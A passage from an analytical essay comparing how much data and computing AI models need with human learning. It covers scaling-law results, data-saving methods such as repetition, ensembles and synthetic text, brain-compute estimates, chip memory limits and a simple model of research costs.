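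Another problem is that the Chinchilla law treats model size and data separately, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens improves a small model and a large one by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on small collections of text. The larger the model, the more it gained from extra text, so extra parameters help less when text is scarce.

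Laws that link the two quantities fit better. One of them, in *Skaling* (2026), made errors about a third as large as the Chinchilla law's when predicting the losses of larger models in one set of experiments. Xu and colleagues fitted another, which gives the loss of an infinitely large model that has trained repeatedly on U billion tokens:

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

For 280 million tokens, L is about 2.9. Doubling the text would reduce the second term by only 8%. The better formula therefore still implies a limit on how much larger models can help.

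The most direct evidence comes from models trained on about as many words as a child hears. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models 200 million tokens and let them read the text as often as helped. With carefully chosen settings, the loss was close to:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so making it 70,000 times larger, about the size of the brain, would hardly improve it. The curve rests on only four model sizes, and a different kind of network might behave differently. But for this kind, size alone can't turn 200 million tokens into an adult's command of language.

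Biology also suggests that a brain's exact size matters less than one might expect. Gwern points out that brain volume has only a small effect on human intelligence, and that people can cope with losing a large part of the brain if it happens early enough. Both observations are consistent with the brain having many more connections than its data require. They make it less likely that a 20-fold difference in size between the brain and a leading model explains a gap of tens of thousands of times in sample efficiency.

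Size may explain more of the gap in driving. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with N parameters can't get its loss below E + A/N^a, however much data it trains on. A car's software has to run on the car's own computer, and Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a similar law, Tesla is using billions of miles to make up for a small network, and a larger computer in the car would reduce the miles it needs.

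Gwern thinks size could matter much more with a different training method. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. With small steps, a network can settle into a narrow solution that fits the peculiarities of its examples. Gwern proposes training an extremely large network briefly, at very high learning rates, on a small, varied collection of data. In a process he calls "catapulting", the large steps would keep throwing the network out of narrow solutions until it landed in a broad one that also works on new examples. The network would perform badly until near the end of training and would remember few individual examples, which he compares to the way people forget their early childhood.

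He himself rates this proposal as unlikely to be right. To test it, he suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall, and then trying them on hard problems in arithmetic and image recognition. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't rule the proposal out, since they used much smaller networks and ordinary learning rates.

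### Reading the same text many times

Companies can also use more computing to train a model on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over a text were almost as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text. Further passes helped less and less.

Qin and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with the size of the model. They trained networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters and extended the Chinchilla law to cover repeated text:

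L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + η × D′)^b

Here D is the fresh text, D′ is the repeated text and η (eta) is the value of a repeated token compared with a fresh one. η starts near 1 and falls with each pass, so the benefit of repetition has a ceiling. According to the fitted constants, endless repetition can help a model with 600 million parameters and 300 million tokens at most as much as about 20 times more fresh text would. If the same model has 12 billion tokens, the ceiling is about 5 times. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it is only about 1.6 times, though that estimate goes far beyond the sizes tested.

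Repeating the training text eventually does harm because the model starts to memorise it. Its loss on that text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues saw this with ordinary settings, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their remedy was to strengthen a standard technique called weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A pattern that appears throughout the text keeps restoring the parameters that encode it, but a coincidence in one passage doesn't, so its influence fades. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. Their best single model then matched what the ordinary method would have achieved with 2.1 times as much text. They estimated that an infinitely large model would raise this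 to 2.3 times. The ordinary method in this comparison also repeats the text as many times as is useful, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition.

To further discourage memorising, Xu and colleagues had their models read each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, and predict the next token both times. A model can't rely on remembering an exact phrase if part of it may be missing. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding this method to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it requires extra computing at every step. The loss of their largest model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Its score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

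Averaging the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble, saves more data. Kim and colleagues trained each network on the same text, but with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. Averaging may help because each network learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and networks with different starting points learn different ones. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much text. The estimated limit, for infinitely many networks of infinite size, is 5.17 times as much text.

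Running an ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much computing as running one. Kim and colleagues reduced this with distillation, which means training one network on text that others produce. They had the ensemble generate new text, mixed it with the original text and trained a single network on the mixture. That network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Kim and colleagues also tried these ideas on a case closer to the new-skill comparison. They took a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight scored 40.6% on a set of mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens with previously published settings scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. Some of it comes from better settings, because updating the parameters after smaller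 batches of text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. They didn't make the same change for the model trained on all 73 billion tokens.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, achieved the largest saving in pretraining. They used a network with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of web text, fewer than most people hear in childhood. Their method makes a large ensemble cheaply:

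1. Train a network for two passes over the text, starting with a high learning rate and ending with a low one, and save a copy.
2. Raise the learning rate again, so that the network moves away from that solution and finds another, and save a copy after two more passes.
3. After a few rounds, also train the network to match the probabilities that its previous copy gave to every possible next token. These contain more information than the correct token alone, such as which wrong answers were nearly right.
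4. Use a small amount of held-back text to decide how much weight each copy's predictions should get.

After 960 passes, the ensemble matched the loss that a standard program would have reached with 12.9 times as much text. Its average score on three easy science and common-sense tests matched what a standard program would have scored with 16 times as much text. The method uses learning rates that rise and fall, as Gwern suggested, but it doesn't test his idea because the network was about a thousand times smaller than the ones he has in mind and trained for hundreds of passes instead of briefly.

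Saving data this way takes a lot of computing. The networks processed 96 billion tokens in all, about 75 times the 1.29 billion fresh tokens they replaced. A company that can still get more text cheaply has little reason to do this, which may be why the leading developers haven't tried harder to save data.

### Making more text out of less

A language model can also write new training text, most simply by paraphrasing each document, for example as a table or as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrasing worked better than repeating the original text for small models with little text. The advantage disappeared as models grew, and they predict that paraphrasing will be useless for models with 7 billion parameters or more once text is plentiful. The comparison also leaves out the text used to train the model that wrote the paraphrases.

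Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, produces new training text without relying on a stronger model. Developers first find pairs of documents on related subjects in the existing training text. They then train a model to write the second document of a pair given the first, which requires it to infer what the two have in common. The model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developers add these to the training text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes no direct use of connections between them.

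Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training, which is much closer to commercial scale than the other experiments. The method beat simple repetition. On question-answering tests, it produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much real text. If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, 60% of that improvement is equivalent to about 6 times as much text (20^0.6 ≈ 6). The method used a separately trained program to find related documents, so it isn't entirely self-contained either.

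Other researchers train models on patterns unrelated to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change value according to a rule about their neighbours. Lee and colleagues (2026) generated many such grids, each with its own randomly chosen rule, and kept those that were neither too regular nor too chaotic. Before showing a language model any text, they trained it to predict how the grids would develop. To do well, the model has to work out a hidden rule from examples, which is also useful when reading.

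Lee and colleagues reported that 164 million tokens of these patterns lowered perplexity by 5.7% in a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They also found that the patterns worked better than ordinary text in the same role, even when there was ten times as much text. This suggested that a computer could generate unlimited quantities of useful priors without any human data.

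The benefit of training on patterns from cellular automata hasn't held up well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the experiments and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. It then changed the size of the random numbers that some of the parameters start with. That improved the model trained without the patterns by 9.0%, and adding the patterns no longer made a difference. It seems that the patterns had mostly made up for a poor choice of starting numbers.

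Training on artificial patterns still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting numbers. A child hears roughly that much language, so the result gives some support to the idea that built-in priors help a learner with little data. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared. When Stern and colleagues kept the total computing equal, rereading the text always reduced the loss at least as much as training on the patterns. Models also quickly forgot how to predict the patterns once they started training on text. Mixing some patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't clearly improve the models' use of language.

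### Practising in a learned simulator

For skills that involve taking actions, a program can reduce the real experience it needs by practising in a world model, a simulator that it has learned from data. EfficientZero V2, which beat the human score in a little over half of the Atari games after two hours of play, uses this method. As it plays, it trains a network to predict what each action will lead to and how many points will follow. Before each move, it simulates the consequences of a sample of possible actions, discards the less promising half and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It then trains itself to choose the action that this search selected. It also reanalyses old games with its improved simulator, so it can learn from each real move several times.

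Dreamer 4, a program that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, learned a simulator of the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside it, never in the real game. It was the first program to learn from recordings alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row, and it did better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. Only 100 of the 2,500 hours needed to include a record of which keys the player had pressed, because the program could learn how the game world behaves from the remaining video. This suggests that robots might learn a lot from ordinary video and need only a few demonstrations with their own controls.

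The 100-fold saving is much larger than any for text, but it applies to one game, and even 2,500 hours is more than 100 days of continuous play. A simulator is also limited by the data it was built from, so the program can't practise realistically for a rare event that never appears in the recordings. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in learned simulators, and they still use far more driving data than a teenager learning to drive does.

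Language models have no comparable simulator for reinforcement learning. They contain a lot of knowledge about the world, but developers can't easily separate that knowledge from the way the models respond and turn it into a practice environment. Programming tasks have had little need for a simulator because running the real code takes few resources. A simulator would be more useful for work that is slow or expensive to repeat, such as negotiating a contract. Nobody has yet shown a learned simulator broad enough for such work.

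### Do the savings multiply?

Savings multiply only if they come from different sources, and most of the savings for text overlap. Multiplying them all (7 for infinite parameters, 12.9 for q0, 6 for synthetic documents and 1.3 for hidden tokens) gives a factor of about 700, which overstates the combined saving.

Kim and colleagues show a case where the gains from different methods do multiply. Strong weight decay in an infinitely large model had the same effect as 2.29 times as much text. Adding ensembling raised this to 5.17 times, a further factor of about 2.3. By contrast, in the experiment with cellular automata, combining the patterns with the better starting numbers reduced perplexity by about 9%, the same as the starting numbers alone. If the two gains had been independent, the reduction would have been about 14%.

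The factor of 7 for infinite parameters doesn't belong in the product either, because the estimate of 5.17 already assumes infinitely large networks, and q0 used a network that was very large for its 100 million tokens. Synthetic documents and repetition both extract more from the same text, so a model already trained on that text hundreds of times may gain less from synthetic documents. Qin and colleagues say they didn't test combinations of such methods.

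The largest reduction in pretraining data measured in these experiments is therefore about 13-fold by loss, or 16-fold by test scores. Multiplying the 20-fold ceiling for repetition by the extra factor of 2.3 from ensembling gives a more optimistic estimate of about 45-fold. An experiment would need to confirm this, since the two figures come from different models and different text.

Larger models and more computing would still leave Llama 3 70B far from closing the lifetime gap. It trained on about 54,000 times as much text as a person meets by 18. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 3.3 trillion tokens, which reduces the ratio to about 12,000. This saving probably multiplies with the others, because it only undoes the decision to train a smaller model for longer. If q0's 12.9-fold saving also applied in full, about 250 billion tokens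 would be enough, or 900 times as many as a person gets. With the optimistic factor of 45 instead, the ratio would be about 260.

These savings may not hold at such a scale. Mandal and colleagues started with 100 million tokens, and 250 billion is 2,500 times more. Kim and colleagues found that the savings stayed about the same up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that this would continue. Qin and colleagues, however, found that repetition helps less as models and datasets grow. The two results don't directly conflict, because Kim and colleagues considered infinitely large networks and compared them with a method that already used repetition. But the result from Qin and colleagues is the greater concern for commercial models, which have a fixed size and start with trillions of tokens.

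Even with the known methods, a model thus needs hundreds to thousands of times as much data as a person to reach the same loss. How much this gap matters depends on how well a machine has to predict text before it can do what people do. A network that learned to reason at a loss of 3.0 would need far less data than one that has to match Llama 3 70B, but nobody has built a network that reasons at that loss.

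## How much computing hardware would it take?

Methods that save data use extra computing, so a shortage of hardware might be keeping machines from learning as people do. We can check this by estimating how much computing a brain does and comparing it with how much the machines AI companies already own can do.

### Estimating the brain's speed

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough to perform any mental task that the brain performs. He summarised his answer in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

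He relied most on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which crosses its synapses and makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second. One FLOP is enough to add a spike's effect to the receiving neuron's total, and he allows up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated:

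10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for computing whether each neuron fires, which adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for 100 billion neurons. He includes the changes in the brain that store what a person learns, because learning a new task is one of the things the brain can do. These changes are a large source of uncertainty, but many of them are slow, so he thinks they plausibly fit in the same range.

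The weakest assumption is about how much of the brain's detail matters. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, imitating a single realistic neuron may take a whole artificial network, which could mean that imitating the brain takes about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might not need to imitate each one individually. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

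Carlsmith also tried methods that don't depend on counting spikes. One starts with the computing power a machine needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For example, the network EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to match that rate. Suppose that fully matching human vision takes 1,000 times more, and that the brain does this job with 0.03% of its neurons, though Carlsmith calls such inputs "very made-up". The whole brain would then be equivalent to 10¹³ ÷ 0.0003, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

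Another method starts from the brain's energy use. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Matching the brain could still take more than that, because the brain may not work by this kind of arithmetic.

| Starting point | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
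|---|---|
| Spikes crossing synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| The retina, using networks that predict its cells' signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| The visual cortex, with high assumptions | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication in the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| The energy limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the brain to an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks. The bridge shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might need fewer.

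### A lifetime of computing

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's central estimate does this much computing by the age of 30:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Companies had passed that total by 2024, when Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, or nearly a thousand lifetimes.

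Some leading models use less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that most of its recent leading models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, though a reply noted that the largest Claude models may be exceptions. Even 10²⁶ FLOP equals a hundred lifetimes of human brain computation.

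An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a single chip may have the brain's raw speed. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If so, the data centre could do 30 years of a brain's computing in about 11 minutes at full speed. But chips rarely reach full speed, and a lifetime is hard to divide among a million chips because a child's earlier actions affect what the child sees later.

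If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, machines don't lack raw speed. A 30-year life would take more computing than GPT-6 Astra's training only if the brain needed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10²¹, a figure Carlsmith thought unlikely, those 30 years would take 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times as much as Astra's training. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, companies would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in a little over four years, so even then the hardware shortfall would be temporary.

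By the age of 18, the human brain has done about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and encountered about 280 million tokens of language, which works out to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token. Training Llama 3 70B took 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 5,000 times less. The comparison is loose, since most of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body running. But it fits the idea that people need less data partly because their brains do more computation on each piece of it.

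Using more computation per token isn't enough. Training a network like today's, but with 100 trillion parameters (one for each synapse in the brain), on a single pass through 280 million tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, far less than it took to train Llama 3 70B. Companies could easily afford that, but the experiments on small collections of text suggest that the network would perform poorly.

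### Lifetime and evolution anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work to forecast how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She compared several biological reference points, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while a person grows up. Using this anchor means assuming that engineers have a learning program about as good as a newborn's brain.

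The evolution anchor assumes that they have to find such a program by repeating what natural selection did. Cotra counted the computing in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, most of which were tiny, wormlike animals:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years for that. Cotra put little weight on either extreme and preferred intermediate estimates based mainly on how the training needs of neural networks grow with their size.

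Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that an engineered method uses computing differently from a brain or natural selection, so biological totals can't predict how much it will need. As an example, he said nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

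The past few years support Yudkowsky on the lifetime anchor. Training runs have used up to a thousand times as much computing as the anchor, and the models still need far more text than a child does. They have also become extremely capable, which nobody could have predicted from the 10²⁴ figure alone. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against a more modest use of the anchor. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, at least one learning method reaches adult competence on 10²⁴ FLOP, so efficient learning doesn't inherently take more computing than companies have.

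The computing needed to find the method falls between the two anchors and depends on how many lifetimes researchers would have to simulate. In the example of 30 possible inborn drives, testing each drive separately took 31 training runs. If each run took 10²⁴ FLOP, Colossus 2 could in principle finish all of them in under six hours. Testing every combination would take about a billion runs and 21,000 years. Researchers could do much of this work with smaller networks and shorter childhoods, but only if the results still held at full size. The number of trials therefore affects the hardware needed far more than whether a brain performs 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

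### One graphics card or a thousand

Byrnes thinks the right method would need very little hardware. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs, could run at human speed an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumed that people had already discovered the method and spent a few years refining it. He has since said he expects about one such card to be enough for training as well.

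He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but chooses lower values: about 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate closer to 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike. He suspects that neurons, though enormously complicated biologically, play a much simpler role in the brain's algorithm. A transistor, the tiny switch used to build chips, also takes dozens of numbers to describe fully, but in a computer it only has to be on or off.

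Byrnes also expects a large saving from running the brain's algorithm instead of simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He guesses that this saves a factor of about 100 but doesn't justify the number. He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10¹³.

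He argues from human childhood that training an AI could take little computing. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has done only about 20 times as much computing as it will do in the next year of work. For current AI, the corresponding ratio is several hundred million, by one estimate. If a machine learned as the brain does, a card that could run it could also train it, though this would take 20 years at human speed. A thousand cards could do it in about a week if the work could be divided among them.

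The 2026 LessWrong essay predicts that training will need at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer card provides, mainly because nearly every known way to save data requires more computing. Programs such as EfficientZero V2 learn quickly in small, closed games, but the essay argues that learning language, physics and social life together would take far more computing. It also argues that the brain probably has no learning rule that would outperform backpropagation on chips.

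He is less sure about running the finished system. Companies have strong reasons to compress a trained model, so an AI of human ability might run on one card even if training it took more than one.

Byrnes replies that his estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, not on sample efficiency. That total already includes any replay or planning the brain does.

This is a strong answer to the claim that saving data must always require a great deal of computing. The LessWrong essay covers only methods found so far, by researchers who had plenty of text and little reason to economise, so it is limited evidence about future methods. But Byrnes's argument depends on several favourable guesses all being right. If they are wrong and a lifetime takes Carlsmith's 10²⁴ FLOP, one RTX 4090 would need about 380 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need less than five months,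 so Carlsmith's central estimate fits the LessWrong essay's figure better than Byrnes's.

Either figure is small compared with the computing power companies have, since Colossus 2 is about 18,000 times faster than a thousand RTX 4090s. The dispute matters mainly because it affects who could build such a learner. If Byrnes is right, a hobbyist could do it once the method became public, and governments could hardly control it by monitoring data centres. But the LessWrong author's estimate is a minimum, so possibly only the largest companies could afford the training.

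### Memory and the movement of data

The chips also need enough memory. Carlsmith assumed that it would be available, but a network the size of the brain needs a lot. At 2 bytes each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes. An H200, a later version of the H100, holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the network would take about 1,400 of them. Training usually requires about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also keeps a record of how each one has been changing. That comes to 1,600 terabytes, or more than 11,000 chips. The leading companies have that many, but a small laboratory doesn't.

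Byrnes doubts that a machine would need one parameter per synapse. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the higher figure wouldn't fit on one card, although Byrnes stands by his prediction. He also came to think that a learner needs much more capacity than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations until the evidence favours one. That is another reason to expect training to need more memory than running the finished system.

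Chips are also limited by how quickly they can fetch parameters from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes a second, or 500 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. If it uses each parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition, it does 10¹² FLOP per second, about 1% of its advertised speed. Companies avoid most of this waste by fetching a parameter once and using it for many passages of text or many customers. A single learner that acts in the world and waits to see what happens can't do that, though a thousand copies learning in parallel could.

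Chips are already improving in this respect. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, often limits how fast companies can run models, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 is growing 4.1-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced an index that rates chips for running models, because improvements in running models can be much larger than gains in raw speed. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

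### Would brain-inspired chips help?

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that synapses and neurons both store information and compute with it, whereas computers keep memory and processing apart and use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. The brain therefore doesn't have to fetch its parameters from a separate memory. Its activity is also sparse, with only a small fraction of its neurons firing at any moment. Most language models use a large share of their parameters for every token, whether or not those parameters are relevant to it.

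Updating all 100 trillion of the brain's synapses 100 times a second, at 2 FLOP per update, would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Real brain activity is much sparser. Only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes cross those synapses each second, so at least 99% of the updates would be wasted. Even with that waste, the total over 30 years would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary chips handle such sparse activity poorly, but companies have enough of them to do the work anyway.

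Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's design, are designed to avoid the waste. Intel's Loihi 2 computes only when a spike arrives. Other designs would stack memory and processors in three dimensions so that data travels less far. This is difficult because stacked chips overheat, but sparse activity produces less heat. Zador and colleagues set a long-term goal of a machine that does the work of today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. They add that existing models make poor use of neuromorphic hardware, so the chips won't spread widely until researchers write algorithms designed for them.

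The potential energy saving is large. Zador and colleagues put the electricity for training a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours, roughly 9,500 times less. If the 50 gigawatt-hours powered a training run the size of Grok 4's, the run did about 500 times as much computing as the brain but used only about 19 times as much energy per FLOP. These ratios depend on Carlsmith's central estimate, but they suggest that better chips alone would close a small part of the energy gap.

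Chips that use less power wouldn't close any of the gap in data, because energy efficiency is separate from sample efficiency. If Meta had trained Llama 3 70B on chips that used a thousandth of the power, the model would have needed the same 15 trillion tokens and learned the same things from them. Improving one kind of efficiency can even worsen the other, as in q0, which uses more electricity to learn from less text.

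Zador and colleagues treat AI's inefficient use of energy and data as one problem and trace it to the way engineers design AI. That explanation works for energy, because separating memory from processing is known to waste it, but it doesn't explain why a child needs so few examples to recognise a dog. They propose making networks learn from less data by starting them with useful built-in structure, as the genome does for the brain, and researchers can test this on the chips they already have. Cheaper computing could still help indirectly, because researchers could run more experiments and it would be more worthwhile to use extra computing to reduce the data needed.

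## What would the research and development cost?

The $100 trillion in Lambert's comment is about what the world produces in nine months. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) puts world output this year at $126 trillion. The Fund's October forecast is more than $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). We can work out what would have to be true for the research to cost $100 trillion.

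The world spends a small part of its output on research and development. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, expects this spending to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). At that rate, $100 trillion would pay for all the world's research and development for about 29 years.

The $100 trillion might pay for even more than that, because WIPO usually counts in dollars adjusted for local prices, which give more weight to research in countries where salaries are low. *End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the world spent $2.87 trillion in such dollars, at 2015 prices, on research in 2024, or about 2% of its output. At ordinary exchange rates, world output is $128 trillion and 2% of it is about $2.6 trillion, so $100 trillion would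 cover 39 years of research at that level of spending.

Lambert's $100 trillion is easier to imagine spread over a long period. The IMF projects that world output will grow to $158 trillion by 2031, or about 4.6% a year including inflation. If growth continued at that pace for 30 years, the world would produce about $7,900 trillion, and $100 trillion would be 1.3% of that. This is nearly two-thirds of the share of world output that now goes to all research. Lambert's figure could therefore mean either a huge short-term programme or a large commitment lasting a generation.

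### Chips for research and chips for customers

Lambert's sum covers chips as well as methods, and AI companies already spend heavily on chips. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and the hardware inside them. At that rate, the four companies would take about 150 years to spend $100 trillion. If they increased their spending by 20% every year, they would reach that total in 19 years.

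Not all spending on chips pays for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion went to research and training, mostly for experiments rather than the final training of released models. The other $2 billion paid for running models for users. Amazon and Microsoft also rent many of their chips to other businesses, which use them for many purposes.

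The cost of solving sample efficiency is the extra money that the research needs, including the cost of designing new chips if it turns out to need them. It doesn't include chips that serve customers, because those bring in revenue and companies would buy them whether or not anyone was working on the problem. If we counted every data centre that companies build before someone solves it, the total could well reach $100 trillion, but that would include spending the research didn't require.

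### A simple cost model

We can estimate this extra cost by treating progress as a series of doublings. Each doubling halves the data that a machine needs to reach a given level of skill. Closing a 1,000-fold gap takes about 10 doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and closing a million-fold gap takes about 20. Suppose the first doubling costs C, and each later one costs g times as much as the one before. The total for n doublings is:

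C + Cg + Cg² + … + Cgⁿ⁻¹ = C(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

The table shows the results if the first doubling costs $10 billion. These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured C or g for sample efficiency.

| Cost of each doubling compared with the last (g) | 10 doublings (1,000-fold gap) | 20 doublings (million-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
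| 1.15 times | $0.2 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 1.2 times | $0.26 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 1.5 times | $1.1 trillion | $66 trillion |
| 2 times | $10 trillion | $10,500 trillion |

A total of $100 trillion requires a g of about 1.54 for the million-fold gap, or about 2.6 for the 1,000-fold gap. Lambert's figure is therefore possible in this model, but only if costs rise quickly over a very large gap or extremely quickly over a smaller one.

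The total also depends on where researchers stop, which Lambert left open. With g at 1.5, the last two of the 20 doublings cost $37 trillion, more than half of the total. Researchers could avoid that spending by stopping at a machine that needs four times as much data as a person, which might be just as useful for most purposes.

The number of doublings needed may be closer to 10 than to 20. If the data-saving methods that researchers have already tested worked at full scale, a model like Llama 3 70B would need only 260 to 900 times as much text as a person. Closing the rest of the gap would take eight to ten doublings. Eight doublings would cost about $140 billion with g at 1.15 and $490 billion with g at 1.5.

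The $10 billion for the first doubling is probably more than the experiments themselves would cost. The q0 ensemble's 12.9-fold saving amounts to between three and four doublings, and training its networks took only about 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its full speed could do that in a month, at a rental cost of roughly $1,500. Salaries and failed attempts would have cost much more, but still far less than $10 billion.

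But results from small networks often don't carry over to large ones, and checking them at full size is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour and the same 40% of full speed, a training run the size of Llama 3 70B's costs about $8 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $700 million. A dozen tests at Grok 4's size would use up most of the $10 billion. So C depends mainly on how often researchers have to test their ideas at full size.

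### How quickly does research get harder?

The best evidence on g comes from other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the amount of research in several industries with the progress it produced. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers. That increase happened over about 21 doublings:

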